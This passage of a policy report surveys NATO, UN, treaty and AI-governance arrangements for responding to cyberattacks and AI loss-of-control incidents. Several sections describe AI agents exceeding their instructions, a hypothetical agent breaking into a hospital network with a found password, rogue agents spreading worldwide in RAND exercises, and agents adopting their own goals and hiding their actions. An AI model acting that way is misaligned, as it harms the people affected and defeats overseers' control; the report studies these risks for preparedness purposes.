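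NATO's *Brussels Summit Communiqué* (2021) kept the case-by-case formula but added that the impact of "significant malicious cumulative cyber activities" might in certain circumstances amount to an armed attack. It also said that the allies' response need not be restricted to cyberspace. Defense One (2021) welcomed the cumulative standard as a move from judging single attacks to judging whole campaigns. For example, disabling one hospital might not do enough damage to count as an armed attack, but disabling one every week for a year plausibly could.

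The Tallinn Manual would count a series of small incidents as one armed attack only if they are related and the same attacker, or several acting together, carried them out. The allies have to show this, but the Brussels communiqué gives NATO no common procedure for doing so. It treats the attribution of hybrid activities (campaigns that mix methods such as sabotage, disinformation and hacking) as a sovereign decision for each ally. NATO can send a support team to an ally at any stage of such a campaign if the North Atlantic Council agrees.

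Later statements have mostly repeated the 2021 position. Days after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, a NATO official told Reuters that the alliance would not speculate on how serious a cyberattack would have to be to trigger a collective response, and that any response could include diplomatic and economic measures (Pearson and Landay, 2022). The communiqué of the 2023 Vilnius summit, quoted in The Record's *NATO allies’ new cyber pledges to remain classified*, said that cumulative cyber activities could reach the level of an armed attack and lead the Council to invoke Article 5.

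NATO's latest summit text, *The Ankara Summit Declaration* (8 July 2026), reaffirms Article 5, lists cyber assets among those that complement the alliance's main forces, and announces that NATO is adopting powerful AI models. It does not specify when a cyberattack would trigger Article 5. This omission probably means little, because the declaration is short. DCU's *Don't Look Back in Ankara* (2026) notes that it has only six clauses, against nearly forty points in 2024.

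Five days after Ankara, the Council condemned Russia's "persistent malicious cyber activities" as a threat to the allies' security in NATO's *Statement of condemnation by the North Atlantic Council* (2026). The full text, reprinted in HSToday's *NATO’s North Atlantic Council Condems Russia’s Malicious Cyber Activities*, mentions British and EU statements and the sanctions on people who assist those activities. In it, the allies promise to respond at a time and in a manner of their choosing, but they do not refer to Article 5. In early December, Jean-Charles Ellermann-Kingombe, the official in charge of NATO's cyber work, still said that a large cyberattack could justify invoking the article in some circumstances, according to InternetUA's *НАТО залучає OpenAI та Microsoft на тлі кіберзагроз* (2026).

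### Should NATO publish a threshold?

NATO officials have defended the vagueness from the start. Breaking Defense's *NATO's hews to strategic ambiguity on cyber deterrence* (2014) quotes Sorin Ducaru, who then oversaw the alliance's cyber policy, as arguing that Article 5 was always meant for political decisions in a specific context. His example was 11 September, an attack that the founding members had never contemplated and so would have left off any list of qualifying attacks written in 1949.

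The other argument for ambiguity is that it may deter attackers. Jens Stoltenberg, then NATO's Secretary General, said that the threshold and the response must remain "purposefully vague". A paper in the collection of the National Security Archive, an American research institute, cites this and argues that an attacker who does not know where the threshold is may stay well below it. If NATO announced that it would act after, say, fifty deaths or a billion euros of damage, attackers would know how much harm they could do without provoking a response.

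Critics answer that vagueness deters only an adversary who believes that NATO will eventually act. NATO has never invoked Article 5 over a cyberattack, and an attacker could reasonably conclude that the threshold is very high or that the allies cannot agree on one. The allies have no common definition of an armed attack in cyberspace, so they might spend the first days of a crisis debating the term while the attacker used proxies and false evidence to conceal its role. Precise thresholds, with criteria for when to count smaller attacks together, would let the allies settle some of these questions before a crisis.

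The critics have the better case on moderate attacks, and NATO on the most serious ones. It's hard to imagine a government killing thousands of people by shutting down a grid and expecting the allies to see no armed attack, so the lack of a published number matters little there. A number would also be difficult to apply, because the allies would have to decide whether to count, for example, a patient who died because a hospital had to postpone an operation. But most attackers operate far below the level of the grid example, and the allies could tell them much more clearly which sanctions or countermeasures to expect, without committing themselves on Article 5.

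### The UN cyber norms

NATO's rules cover 32 countries, while the UN cyber norms apply to all UN members because the General Assembly endorsed them by consensus in 2015, after a group of governmental experts drafted them. The norms are voluntary, so ignoring one does not in itself break international law, although the same conduct may violate a binding rule, such as the ban on the use of force.

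Under the UN norm on attribution, states should consider all relevant information before they attribute an incident, including the wider context, the difficulty of attribution and the extent of the consequences. This is sensible advice for a government in Hugging Face's position in July 2026, when the company had detailed records of an intrusion but did not know whose model was behind it. The norm does not set a standard of proof, require the accuser to publish its evidence or provide anyone to check that evidence. The UN has no cyber equivalent of the Secretary-General's Mechanism for biological and chemical weapons.

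States should also not knowingly let anyone use their territory to commit internationally wrongful acts with information technology. In 2021, another group of UN experts explained that the victim should notify the state from which the activity seems to come, and that state should acknowledge the message and make reasonable efforts to help establish what happened. It does not have to monitor all the traffic in its country, and it is not responsible for an attack merely because the attack passed through its networks.

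Because the norm says "knowingly", a government can evade it by claiming that it did not know, although notifying the government makes this claim harder to sustain. Some governments and many academic lawyers believe that a binding duty underlies the norm, because the International Court of Justice ruled in 1949 that a state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used against the rights of others. Other governments doubt that this ruling creates a specific duty for cyberspace.

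Under a third norm, states should respond to appropriate requests for assistance from a state whose critical infrastructure is affected by a malicious operation. They should also respond to requests to stop malicious activity that comes from their own territory. A state can respond by refusing, and the 2021 explanation expects only assistance that a state has the capacity to give. Still, the norm gives a small country whose hospitals have lost their records an agreed basis for asking for help.

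Under two further norms, governments should secure their own critical infrastructure and should not conduct or knowingly support operations that violate international law and intentionally damage another country's. Each state decides which infrastructure is critical. Most list electricity, water, health care and finance, but a company that hosts AI models might not be on any state's list.

Nobody enforces the UN norms, and a victim cannot file a complaint under them, but governments use them to justify accusations and sanctions. In July 2026 the North Atlantic Council accused Russia of disregarding agreed norms of responsible behaviour. That accusation was easier to make because Russia had accepted the norms in 2015.

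### The contact directory and the Global Mechanism

In May 2024, UN members set up a global directory of contact points so that officials know whom to call when they need another government's help. Each participating state can name a diplomatic contact, usually in its foreign ministry, and a technical one, often in its national cyber response team. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) runs the directory and periodically tests whether the contacts respond. More than a hundred states had joined by 2025.

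The directory is the closest thing to a worldwide emergency procedure for cyber incidents, but it only helps states contact each other. A victim can use it to notify the state an attack seems to come from, ask whether the attack was intentional and request help in stopping it. The state that receives the message has no legal duty to answer within 24 hours, whereas the International Health Regulations would impose one. No central office assesses the incident, warns other countries or keeps a record of ignored messages.

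The wider UN discussion has moved to a permanent body. A working group open to all UN members met from 2021 to 2025 and adopted its final report by consensus on 11 July 2025. Meyer (2026), in *Global Cyber Security*, considers the group's major outcome to be the agreement to create the UN's first permanent mechanism on cyber security. Diplomats call it the Global Mechanism because its official name, which refers to information and communications technologies (ICTs), is very long.

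The Global Mechanism's mandate covers threats, norms, international law, confidence-building measures and help for countries with weaker defences, according to Digital Watch's *UN launches Global Mechanism on ICT security, elects chair for 2026–2027*. All UN members can take part in an annual plenary session and two thematic groups, and a conference every five years reviews the work. It has no investigators and no procedure for a state to call a meeting after an attack. The Global Mechanism is for making rules and comparing views, so it does not count as a forum.

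The first session, on 30 and 31 March 2026, dealt with organisation. Members elected Egriselda López, El Salvador's ambassador, as chair for two years. Russia objected to how states had approved the candidacy beforehand, but not to López (Digital Watch, *1st meeting of the organisational session of the Global Mechanism*, 2026). Global Partners Digital (2026), which works on human rights and technology policy, warned that progress could slow and ambitions shrink if members took consensus to mean unanimity.

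The first substantive plenary followed from 20 to 24 July. Russia pressed for legally binding agreements and improvements to the contact directory, according to NAMIB's *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026), an account by a Russian association for information security. The EU wanted states to start using the confidence-building measures they had already agreed on, according to CADE's *EU outlines priorities for confidence-building measures at UN Global Mechanism on cybersecurity* (2026). Russia and Western countries had disagreed in much the same way throughout the working group's four years. Officials could start using the directory properly next month, whereas a binding treaty would take years to negotiate.

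It is unclear whether delegations raised AI at the plenary. NAMIB's summary of the subjects discussed does not list AI separately, but it would fit under threats, and the working group's reports had already covered the risk that AI would make attacks faster and more effective. On 21 July, the second day of the session, OpenAI identified its own models as the cause of the Hugging Face breach. The diplomats responsible for cyber security were in New York at the time, but they had no procedure for taking up the case.

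The two thematic groups are due to meet from 7 to 11 December 2026. AI companies might have useful evidence to offer, but their access is limited. Under rules published by UNODA, businesses and other outside organisations can attend plenaries and review conferences if no state objects to their accreditation. If a state objects, the chair can consult for up to three months, and the accreditation can then be confirmed only by consensus. Accredited organisations can speak and submit papers, but only states negotiate and decide.

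### Criminal attackers

Most cyberattacks are crimes with no proven link to a government, and police deal with them under national law. The main treaty on cybercrime is the Council of Europe's Budapest Convention, which opened for signature in 2001 and now has about 80 parties, including the United States and most of Europe but not Russia or China. Parties must make it a crime to intentionally break into computers, interfere with data or disrupt systems without right. They must also help with each other's investigations and keep a contact point available at all hours.

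After an AI-assisted attack, the rule on preserving evidence may be the most useful part. Police in one country can ask another to have a company keep specified data for at least 60 days while they prepare a formal request to see it. The rule covers electronic evidence of any crime. If investigators of a plague attack feared that an AI developer would delete the suspect's conversations, they could have them preserved within days, even though obtaining them might take months.

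The UN General Assembly adopted a second treaty, the UN Convention against Cybercrime, in December 2024. It opened for signature in Hanoi in October 2025 and needs 40 ratifications to take effect. Russia proposed the treaty, which could eventually bring in countries that refuse to join the Budapest Convention. It covers many of the same offences as the Budapest Convention and also lets states exchange electronic evidence of any serious crime, meaning one with a maximum sentence of at least four years. Human rights groups fear that repressive governments will use this provision to pursue critics abroad.

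Both treaties help a government catch individual attackers, but they do little if the attacker's home state refuses to cooperate. Neither requires that state to extradite its own citizens.

### What changes when the attacker uses AI

Using AI in a cyberattack changes very little legally. Whether a cyberattack is an armed attack depends on its scale and effects, not on whether a person or an AI model wrote the code. A state is responsible for what its agencies do, and for what private groups do on its instructions or under its direction or control. If an intelligence officer sets an AI agent to disable a power grid, the officer's government is as responsible as if the officer had typed every command. The campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 was espionage, and automating most of it did not bring it any closer to an armed attack.

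The law is less settled where an agent exceeds its instructions. Suppose a state's hackers order an agent to copy a hospital's files, and the agent shuts down the intensive care unit while doing so. Most of the Tallinn lawyers thought an operation with sufficiently grave effects can be an armed attack even if nobody intended them, but others disagreed. In a criminal case, prosecutors could easily prove that the hackers intended to break in, but would have more trouble proving that they intended to disrupt the unit. Whether the UN norms apply when nobody told the agent to attack anything is a separate question.

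AI changes the practical side much more. *NATO cyberdefense spending rises 10X as AI threats grow, official says* (Konkel and DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that attackers used AI in recent intrusions into American and Canadian systems. Ellermann-Kingombe told reporters that the time between the discovery of a software flaw and its use by attackers, once as long as years, could shrink to hours or minutes. The Council can meet at short notice, but its 32 governments cannot reach consensus in minutes. AI also makes it easier to run many small attacks at once, which increases the importance of NATO's cumulative approach and of the unsolved problem of proving that the attacks came from the same attacker.

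An attack may also now involve a country that has no dispute with the victim. If hackers in one state use a model running in American data centres to attack a second state, under the norms on territory and assistance the victim could ask the United States to stop them. The United States would not be responsible just because the computers are on its territory, but once notified it should make reasonable efforts to help. None of these rules directly binds the developer, although it may have the best record of what the attacker did. The victim should probably contact the company at the same time, since it can close an account without waiting for a government to reply.

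## What exists for a loss of control over an AI system

No international body is responsible for helping a government when an uncontrolled AI agent enters its networks. Since 2023, governments have created or adapted at least seven arrangements that deal with AI, but none gives a state a procedure it can trigger after an incident. The EU comes closest to having emergency powers, but its powers cover only its own market.

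| Arrangement | Who takes part | Binding? | What it can offer after an incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Scientific Panel | 40 experts | No | A review of the published evidence |
| Global Dialogue on AI Governance | Governments, companies and other groups | No | A discussion at the next annual meeting |
| OECD incident reporting | 38 countries, mostly rich | No | A common format for describing the incident |
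| G7 Hiroshima process | Seven countries, the EU and volunteer companies | No | Companies' accounts of how they manage risk |
| Network of AI safety institutes | Nine countries and the EU | No | Informal technical advice |
| Council of Europe AI convention | States that ratify it, in Europe and elsewhere | Yes | Consultation and exchange of information |
| EU AI Act | 27 countries | Yes | Company reports, investigation and limits on sales in the EU |

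### The UN Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI gets its mandate from the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). Its members serve for three years in a personal capacity and assess existing research. They publish one report a year, which must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", and shorter briefs when they think it necessary. After an incident they can help to establish the facts, but only from evidence that others have released, and they have no right to a company's records. The Panel's brief on the OpenAI agents, published in September 2026, set out options from fields such as aviation and nuclear power and made no recommendations.

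The same resolution created the Global Dialogue, which meets for up to two days a year. The first meeting was on 6 and 7 July 2026 in Geneva, according to a United Nations press briefing. Two weeks later, OpenAI identified its models as the cause of the Hugging Face breach. The next Dialogue is due in New York in 2027. Its chairs will consult governments on "common understandings" about priorities, which is the closest either body comes to making rules.

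Both bodies deal only with non-military AI, so an agent that escaped from an army's laboratory would be outside their mandate. They also lack the support of the United States, which has the most leading AI developers. The General Assembly appointed the Panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. The American delegation called the Panel an overreach of the UN's mandate.

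### Reporting formats, testing and binding rules

The OECD, an economic organisation, has done the most work on how to describe an AI incident. Its *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* lists 29 criteria and leaves each country to decide how to respond. The OECD also runs an incidents monitor, but the OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) shows that the monitor works from press coverage, so it will miss an incident if the company and its victim both keep quiet. The G7's Hiroshima process, which began in 2023, has had a voluntary reporting framework since February 2025. The OECD describes the framework's purpose as encouraging transparency among developers of advanced AI.

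The staff of national AI safety institutes could probably give a victim more practical help than anyone else outside the AI companies. Ten institutes have worked together since 2024. They are those of Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the United States (UK AISI, 2026). China is not a member. After a meeting in San Diego, the group dropped "safety" from its name and narrowed its work to measurement and evaluation (UK government, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*). A government could still ask one of the institutes for advice, but none is obliged to give it.

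The Council of Europe's AI convention, which opened for signature in 2024, is a binding treaty on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Parties must manage the risks of AI systems and give people remedies. They meet to exchange information and can help settle disputes amicably. The treaty exempts national security activities, and it covers research on unreleased systems only if testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. It provides no investigators or emergency procedure.

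The EU AI Act goes much further, requiring developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. Developers can show compliance by following a voluntary code, which gives them two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026). The Commission can demand documents, test a model and order the developer to restrict it or withdraw it from the EU market.

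Withdrawing a model from sale in Europe does not stop an agent running on servers in Texas or Shenzhen. The Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, so a developer could argue that it need not report the escape of an unreleased prototype. The Act also has no procedure for a country outside the EU, such as Brazil, to report an incident and ask for help.

In the United States, California requires large developers to report an incident within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and New York allows 72 hours for safety incidents. Neither law requires state officials to warn a hospital abroad.

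### An agent in a hospital network

Suppose a company in country A runs an AI agent to collect medical research data. The agent finds a working password online, uses it to enter the network of a hospital in country B, and overloads the hospital's records system for two days. Surgeons postpone operations, and two patients die. No one told the agent to enter the hospital's network, and the company does not know at first that the agent did so.

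The BWC does not apply, because there is no pathogen or toxin. The International Health Regulations probably do not apply either, since they concern disease and the patients died of conditions they already had. If the agent had changed drug pump settings and poisoned fifty people, country B might well have to notify WHO, whatever the cause. WHO could then offer medical help, but tracing an AI agent is not part of its work.

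If country B belongs to NATO, it can request consultations under Article 4 on the first day. Article 5 is a poor fit because two unintended deaths probably do not amount to an armed attack. Even if hundreds had died, force would hardly be necessary, since the company would switch the agent off if asked.

The wording of the UN cyber norms does not fit a loss of control well. Under one norm, states should respond to requests for help with "malicious" acts against critical infrastructure, but an act may not count as malicious if no person intended it. The norm on the use of a state's territory concerns internationally wrongful acts, which a private company cannot normally commit. Country B could still use the UN contact directory the same day, without settling these questions, and country A would have little reason to refuse help with a fault in one of its own companies' products.

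Cybercrime treaties cover intentional acts. Police in country B can still open an investigation, since they will not know at first that no person was behind the intrusion. They can also ask country A to have the company's records preserved. If they later conclude that nobody meant to break in, they may have to drop the case. The hospital could then sue the company for damages.

Whether country A has itself broken the law depends on the rules of state responsibility, which the UN's International Law Commission set out in 2001. Courts largely accept these rules as customary law that binds every state. A state is responsible if conduct attributable to it breaches one of its obligations. A private company's conduct is not attributable to its home state just because it is headquartered there. It would be attributable if the government had directed the intrusion or later adopted it as its own.

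The result would probably be different if a government agency had run the agent, because a state is responsible for its agencies' actions even when they exceed their authority. Country B would still have to name the obligation that country A had breached. Governments disagree about whether an intrusion that causes no physical damage violates another state's sovereignty.

Country A can also be responsible for what it failed to do. It has a duty of due diligence, which means taking reasonable steps to stop activities on its territory from harming other states. In 1946, two British warships hit mines in Albanian waters and 44 sailors died. The International Court of Justice never established who had laid the mines, but in 1949 it held Albania responsible because Albania must have known about them and had not warned the ships. In an older case, an arbitration tribunal held Canada responsible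 for fumes from a private smelter that damaged land in Washington State, although nobody had meant any harm.

Due diligence is therefore country B's best legal argument, although governments dispute whether it binds them in cyberspace. It requires reasonable care rather than a guaranteed result, so it is hard to blame a government for failing to stop an agent it did not know about. Before country B can notify country A, it must find out where the agent came from, which Hugging Face could not do by itself in July 2026. Domestic reporting laws would help, because a government that had received a developer's report could no longer claim that it did not know about the agent.

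Country B may want to disable the servers itself. Countermeasures are lawful only against a state that has already broken international law, so country B could not use them if country A were merely slow to act. A plea of necessity requires no earlier violation. It excuses an otherwise unlawful act if that act is the only way to protect an essential interest from grave and imminent danger, and if it does not seriously impair an essential interest of the other state. The plea might cover briefly disabling a few servers when nobody in country A responds, but it would be much weaker if country A's banks also relied on those servers.

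No court automatically has jurisdiction over such a dispute, because the International Court of Justice hears a case only if both states have accepted its authority. The two governments would most likely negotiate, which may be adequate if they are on friendly terms and only one hospital is affected. If the same agent were in hospitals in forty countries, someone would have to coordinate the response, and no one has that role under international law.

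### When to raise the alarm, and what to do next

Researchers began working on these problems before the incidents of 2026. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a study for the American research organisation RAND, found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. Developers' published safety frameworks take inconsistent approaches to escalation, and detection relies on the developers' own tests and monitoring, with little outside validation. The study recommends a shared definition and regular exercises, and says governments should consider mandatory reporting. Its international recommendations mainly call for better coordination and do not specify whom a minister should contact.

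In *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, Gomez and Machado propose an eight-step test for whether to escalate an incident internationally. An assessor first checks that AI was a cause of the incident and that the incident is within scope, which excludes military uses. Some events then go straight to international escalation before anyone has confirmed harm, including help with weapons of mass destruction, theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and loss of control by the developer.

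For other events, the assessor decides whether to judge the incident alone or as part of a pattern, and rates the harm on a five-level scale. A less severe incident can still qualify if it takes several countries to contain it, or if it does irreversible harm beyond the country where it happened. A near miss can justify an alert if other developers or countries face the same risk.

The hospital intrusion would qualify at the third step. Gomez and Machado applied the test to real incidents and compared it with the EU AI Act and California's law. They concluded that rules that require confirmed harm can trigger a response too late, because the developer that first detects the danger often cannot observe any harm it causes. They also found that loss of control is among the most weakly defined areas, and that the data for some triggers is scattered among companies and governments. A government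 that decided to escalate an incident would also currently have to choose which body to notify.

Gruetzemacher's framework for responding after the alarm divides manageable incidents into "adversarial" ones, in which an AI system deliberately undermines human control, and "accidental" ones, such as many agents interacting faster than people can supervise them. Accidental incidents call for automatic circuit-breakers, like the rules that halt trading when a stock market crashes. Adversarial ones call for measures that officials authorise in stages, because the system may adapt. In both cases, responders have to remove the threat before they lift the restrictions, or the incident can begin again.

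The framework has three classes of severity and introduces international action earlier for adversarial incidents than for accidental ones. It is a conceptual scheme for catastrophes, so it offers little guidance on an event as small as the Hugging Face breach. It also leaves out detection, verification and geopolitics. Gruetzemacher acknowledges that responding to a system entrenched around the world would require either coordination or violations of other countries' sovereignty. Governments would need a forum largely to avoid such violations, so leaving out geopolitics is a serious omission for anyone designing one.

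The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness* summarises a closed discussion among 36 experts from governments, AI companies, safety institutes, universities and civil society in 12 countries, held in London in December 2025 as part of the Athens Roundtable. It reports that many organisations have response plans that nobody has tested. It also reports that safety institutes have the expertise but no enforcement powers, while the regulators who have those powers lack the expertise. Giving the institutes enforcement powers might make companies less willing to cooperate with them voluntarily.

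Most participants wanted common international practices, but some thought that countries' risk tolerances and capacities differ too much. The organisers suggested systems that can exchange information without following identical rules. Their summary reports ideas that gained notable support, not a consensus. The discussion was anonymous, so readers cannot tell whether the government officials agreed with the campaigners.

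China already has a domestic framework for AI incidents. Its 2025 National Emergency Response Plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Official guidelines for generative AI services define four levels of severity and follow China's usual four phases of prevention, early warning, response and recovery. A separate framework document lists loss of control as a risk. Zhang and colleagues compared Chinese laws, standards and voluntary commitments with European and American rules.

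Zhang and colleagues found that current Chinese rules mostly target harmful content and ordinary security problems, and recommended that developers commit in advance to safety measures that apply once their systems reach set levels of capability. Their study focuses on prevention and relies on documents, which cannot establish how officials would behave in an emergency. Still, the Chinese government has decided that the state should plan for an AI emergency. A foreign government might therefore find an official there who recognised the problem, even though China is outside the institutes' network.

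### Rehearsing a loss of control

RAND has also tried to find out how American officials would react. Its "Day After AGI" exercises simulate a meeting of the president's senior security advisers. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a hypothetical system that could match people at any intellectual task. Girven counts 52 sessions of nine scenarios. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four sessions of Robot Insurgency, the scenario closest to a loss of control.

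The two-hour sessions began in spring 2025. Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former American officials, seven of them at the most senior level, and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. The players first learned that a cyberattack on vehicles, robots and infrastructure had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and that similar attacks were happening worldwide. Nobody knew who was responsible. A week later in the game, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack, were spreading around the world and had begun taking over factories.

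The players' choices depended heavily on whom they blamed. If they blamed China, they considered the incident an act of war and wanted to forestall Chinese moves elsewhere, for example around Taiwan. If they blamed a rogue AI agent, they wanted China's rapid help in locking down networks. The two responses were hard to combine, and the players also looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating suspect data centres and protecting critical infrastructure.

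Nobody played a foreign government, so the players could only say whom they would like to contact. In all four sessions they said cooperation with other countries, including China, would be vital, and they wanted a back channel to Beijing set up in advance. They also wanted diplomatic plans ready, because arranging cooperation from nothing would take too long. Smith and colleagues do not record any group turning to the UN, NATO or another international organisation. That may be because the game was about advising an American president, but it is also consistent with the lack of an obvious body to call.

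Exercises like this are good at showing what people find they need, but they are poor evidence of how likely the scenario is or what a real government would do. The players all worked from an American point of view, many already had an interest in AI, and they risked nothing politically by proposing to cooperate with China. The organisers also told them the true cause after a week, whereas a real government might have to wait much longer.

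The Canadian think tank CIGI held a full-day exercise with the government's Privy Council Office in spring 2025. *AI National Security Scenarios*, CIGI's paper drawing on the exercise, explores a range of futures for AI and urges governments to assess the most challenging ones immediately. CIGI describes the findings as preliminary.

### The case for using existing bodies

Loss of control may not need its own international body. In February 2024 experts met in London to discuss a UN proposal for monitoring AI risks, reporting incidents and coordinating emergency responses. The Royal Society's summary, *The United Nations' role in international AI governance*, says it was unclear what would count as an AI-specific incident, because AI is a set of tools used in every sector. A driverless car crash, for example, could be a matter for both AI and transport authorities. Similarly, the hospital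 in country B would call its national cyber agency first, even if there were an AI body in Geneva.

Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, criticise the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI for treating the Hugging Face breach mainly as a failure of model alignment. They see a failure of corporate oversight and complain that the Panel sidelined well-tested rules on corporate liability. Mehta (2026), in *Out of Bounds*, finds deep flaws in both the leading laboratories' cybersecurity and the regulation of AI. The Panel partly agrees, saying the immediate lesson is that basic cybersecurity practices were overlooked, but it is more worried that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals and hide what they are doing.

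Liability is a good way to make companies more careful, because a developer that expects to pay for damage has a strong reason to secure its tests. But a lawsuit takes years and needs a known defendant, so it does little to help a hospital in the first days of an intrusion.

Cyber agencies can act that quickly if they adapt. At a workshop held by the American standards agency, NIST (2026), Kyriakos Lambros of the security company Zenity argued that responders should adapt their existing plans for AI rather than start again, because the usual stages still apply but agents expose a weakness in each. Detection, for instance, may depend on signals in the model's reasoning, and containment has to limit what the agent is authorised to do. Responders who lack the developer's data will struggle with both.

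Existing bodies could probably handle a single intrusion that ends when the developer switches the agent off. They would do much worse if copies of an agent were running under different operators in several countries, or if the developer denied that the agent was its own. Each national agency would see part of the incident, and none would be responsible for combining the reports or warning countries the agent had not yet reached. Governments could fix much of this without creating a new agency, for example by giving the UN's cyber contact directory a small office to collect reports and pass on warnings.

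## How these bodies responded to past biological and cyber incidents

Many of the treaties' procedures have never been used in response to a real attack, and those that have usually took longer than the treaty texts suggest. The US government used none of them in response to the 2001 anthrax letters, the deadliest biological attack in modern American history.

### The anthrax letters of 2001

In September and October 2001, someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to journalists in New York and Florida and to two senators in Washington. By the Justice Department's count, five people died and 17 others fell ill. Officials did not recognise an attack at first. When a photo editor in Florida became the first known victim, the American health secretary mentioned that the editor had recently drunk water from a stream.

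The United States handled the 2001 anthrax letters itself. It did not complain to other states under the BWC or ask the UN Secretary-General to investigate, and WHO's rules at the time required countries to report only cholera, plague and yellow fever. It also had little need for an international body. According to the Justice Department, the investigation spanned six continents and involved more than 10,000 interviews, and 29 laboratories helped with the science.

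Even with those resources, the case took more than eight years. The FBI spent much of that time investigating the wrong scientist, Steven Hatfill, who later received a government settlement worth $5.8 million. In February 2010 it closed the case and named Bruce Ivins, an army medical researcher, as solely responsible. Ivins had died in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. closes case on anthrax letters*. A National Academy of Sciences panel concluded in 2011 that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the spores came from.

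An international body would probably not have found the culprit any faster, but it might have been useful for examining whether the United States was guarding its anthrax stocks as the BWC requires. Other governments could reasonably have raised that question, because Ivins worked in a laboratory that kept anthrax for defensive research, but none of them called a formal meeting to do so.

### The UN investigation in Syria

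The fullest use of the Secretary-General's Mechanism concerned chemical weapons. On 19 March 2013, people in Khan al-Assal, a village near Aleppo, began to collapse and die without visible wounds. Syria's government blamed rebels and, the next day, asked the UN to investigate. The Secretary-General set up a mission on 21 March, and an advance team reached Cyprus on 7 April and waited there, according to the United Nations' *Identical letters dated 13 December 2013 from the Secretary-General* (2013).

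A disagreement about scope delayed the investigation. Syria wanted the UN to investigate only Khan al-Assal, but France and Britain had reported attacks elsewhere in the country, and the UN insisted that it had to consider every credible allegation. Syria and the UN did not agree on terms until the middle of August. The inspectors arrived in Damascus on 18 August, five months after the Khan al-Assal attack.

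Three days later, rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, on the edge of the same city. Dozens of governments asked the Secretary-General to send the inspectors there, and the Security Council supported an investigation. Syria agreed on 25 August, and from the next day the warring parties held their fire for five hours a day while the team interviewed survivors and took samples. The team's report came out on 16 September, less than four weeks after the attack. UN News' *‘Clear and convincing’ evidence of chemical weapons use in Syria* (2013) quotes the report's finding that surface-to-surface rockets had delivered the sarin.

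The inspectors never reached Khan al-Assal, because fighting made the trip too dangerous. By the time they could work in Syria, soil samples from the village would have proved almost nothing, and the government could not recover the blood samples it had taken from victims. The team therefore relied on interviews and hospital records. It concluded that a chemical from the same family as sarin had poisoned people, but found no trace of the chemical itself.

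Other governments offered to fill such gaps. Russia supplied a report on samples from Khan al-Assal, and France one on samples from Saraqueb, a town that had suffered a smaller attack in April. Both governments reported sarin. The United Nations team used neither report as proof, because it could not verify who had handled the samples. However, one victim of the Saraqueb attack had died on the way to a hospital in Turkey, where members of the team observed the autopsy and had the tissue tested. The results indicated sarin.

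Governments reported 16 chemical attacks in Syria. The UN team found seven of the reports credible enough to pursue and confirmed the use of chemical weapons in five. Its mandate covered only whether chemical weapons had been used, so it did not name the culprits (Inter Press Service, *U.N. Team Confirms Syria Chemical Attack but Not Culpability*, 2013). Outside analysts used the rocket trajectories in the team's report to argue that the Ghouta rockets had come from government territory, but Russia continued to blame the rebels.

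The collective response did not depend on the report either. The United States had threatened air strikes, and on 14 September, before the report was published, it agreed with Russia on the main terms of a plan for Syria to give up its chemical weapons. The Security Council made the plan binding two weeks later. The inspectors' findings probably helped by making it very hard to deny that the attack had happened.

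A biological investigation would be harder. Sarin acts within minutes, so investigators knew where and when to look. People infected with plague fall ill days later, perhaps in another country. The mission in Syria could also borrow experts and designated laboratories from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which does not deal with plague. No Secretary-General has used the Mechanism to investigate a suspected biological weapon. If the attacker had used an AI model, the developer could also have deleted the conversations by the end of a five-month wait.

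### Russia's complaint about Ukraine

In March 2022, soon after invading Ukraine, Russia alleged that the United States was funding military biological laboratories there. The United States and Ukraine denied it, and the UN's disarmament office said repeatedly that it knew of no biological weapons programme in Ukraine. Russia raised the matter at several Security Council meetings and then turned to the procedures in the BWC.

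On 29 June 2022, Russia asked for a formal meeting of the parties to the Biological Weapons Convention (Quinn, 2022, *Russia Calls Meeting of Biological Weapons Convention*). This was only the second such meeting in the treaty's history, according to UNODA. The first, in 1997, dealt with Cuba's accusation that an American aircraft had released crop-eating insects. Diplomats spent July agreeing on arrangements for the 2022 meeting, and the substantive sessions ran from 5 to 9 September. Delegations from 89 parties attended eight closed sessions (Quinn, 2022, *U.S., Ukraine Refute Russian Bioweapons Charges*).

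Ten weeks after the request, the parties adopted a report recording that they had reached no consensus on the outcome (United Nations, 2022). Eight states gave Russia limited support, while more than five times as many backed the United States and Ukraine, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russia’s alleged bioweapons claims have few supporters*. But because of the consensus rule, the accused states received no official verdict, and Russia could go on describing its questions as unanswered.

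On 24 October Russia became the first state to ask the Security Council for an investigation under Article VI. Its draft resolution would have created a commission of all fifteen Council members, which would report by 30 November. According to *Ukraine* (2022), by the nonprofit Security Council Report, some members wanted the text to spell out how the commission would work because it would set a precedent, but Russia put its first draft to the vote.

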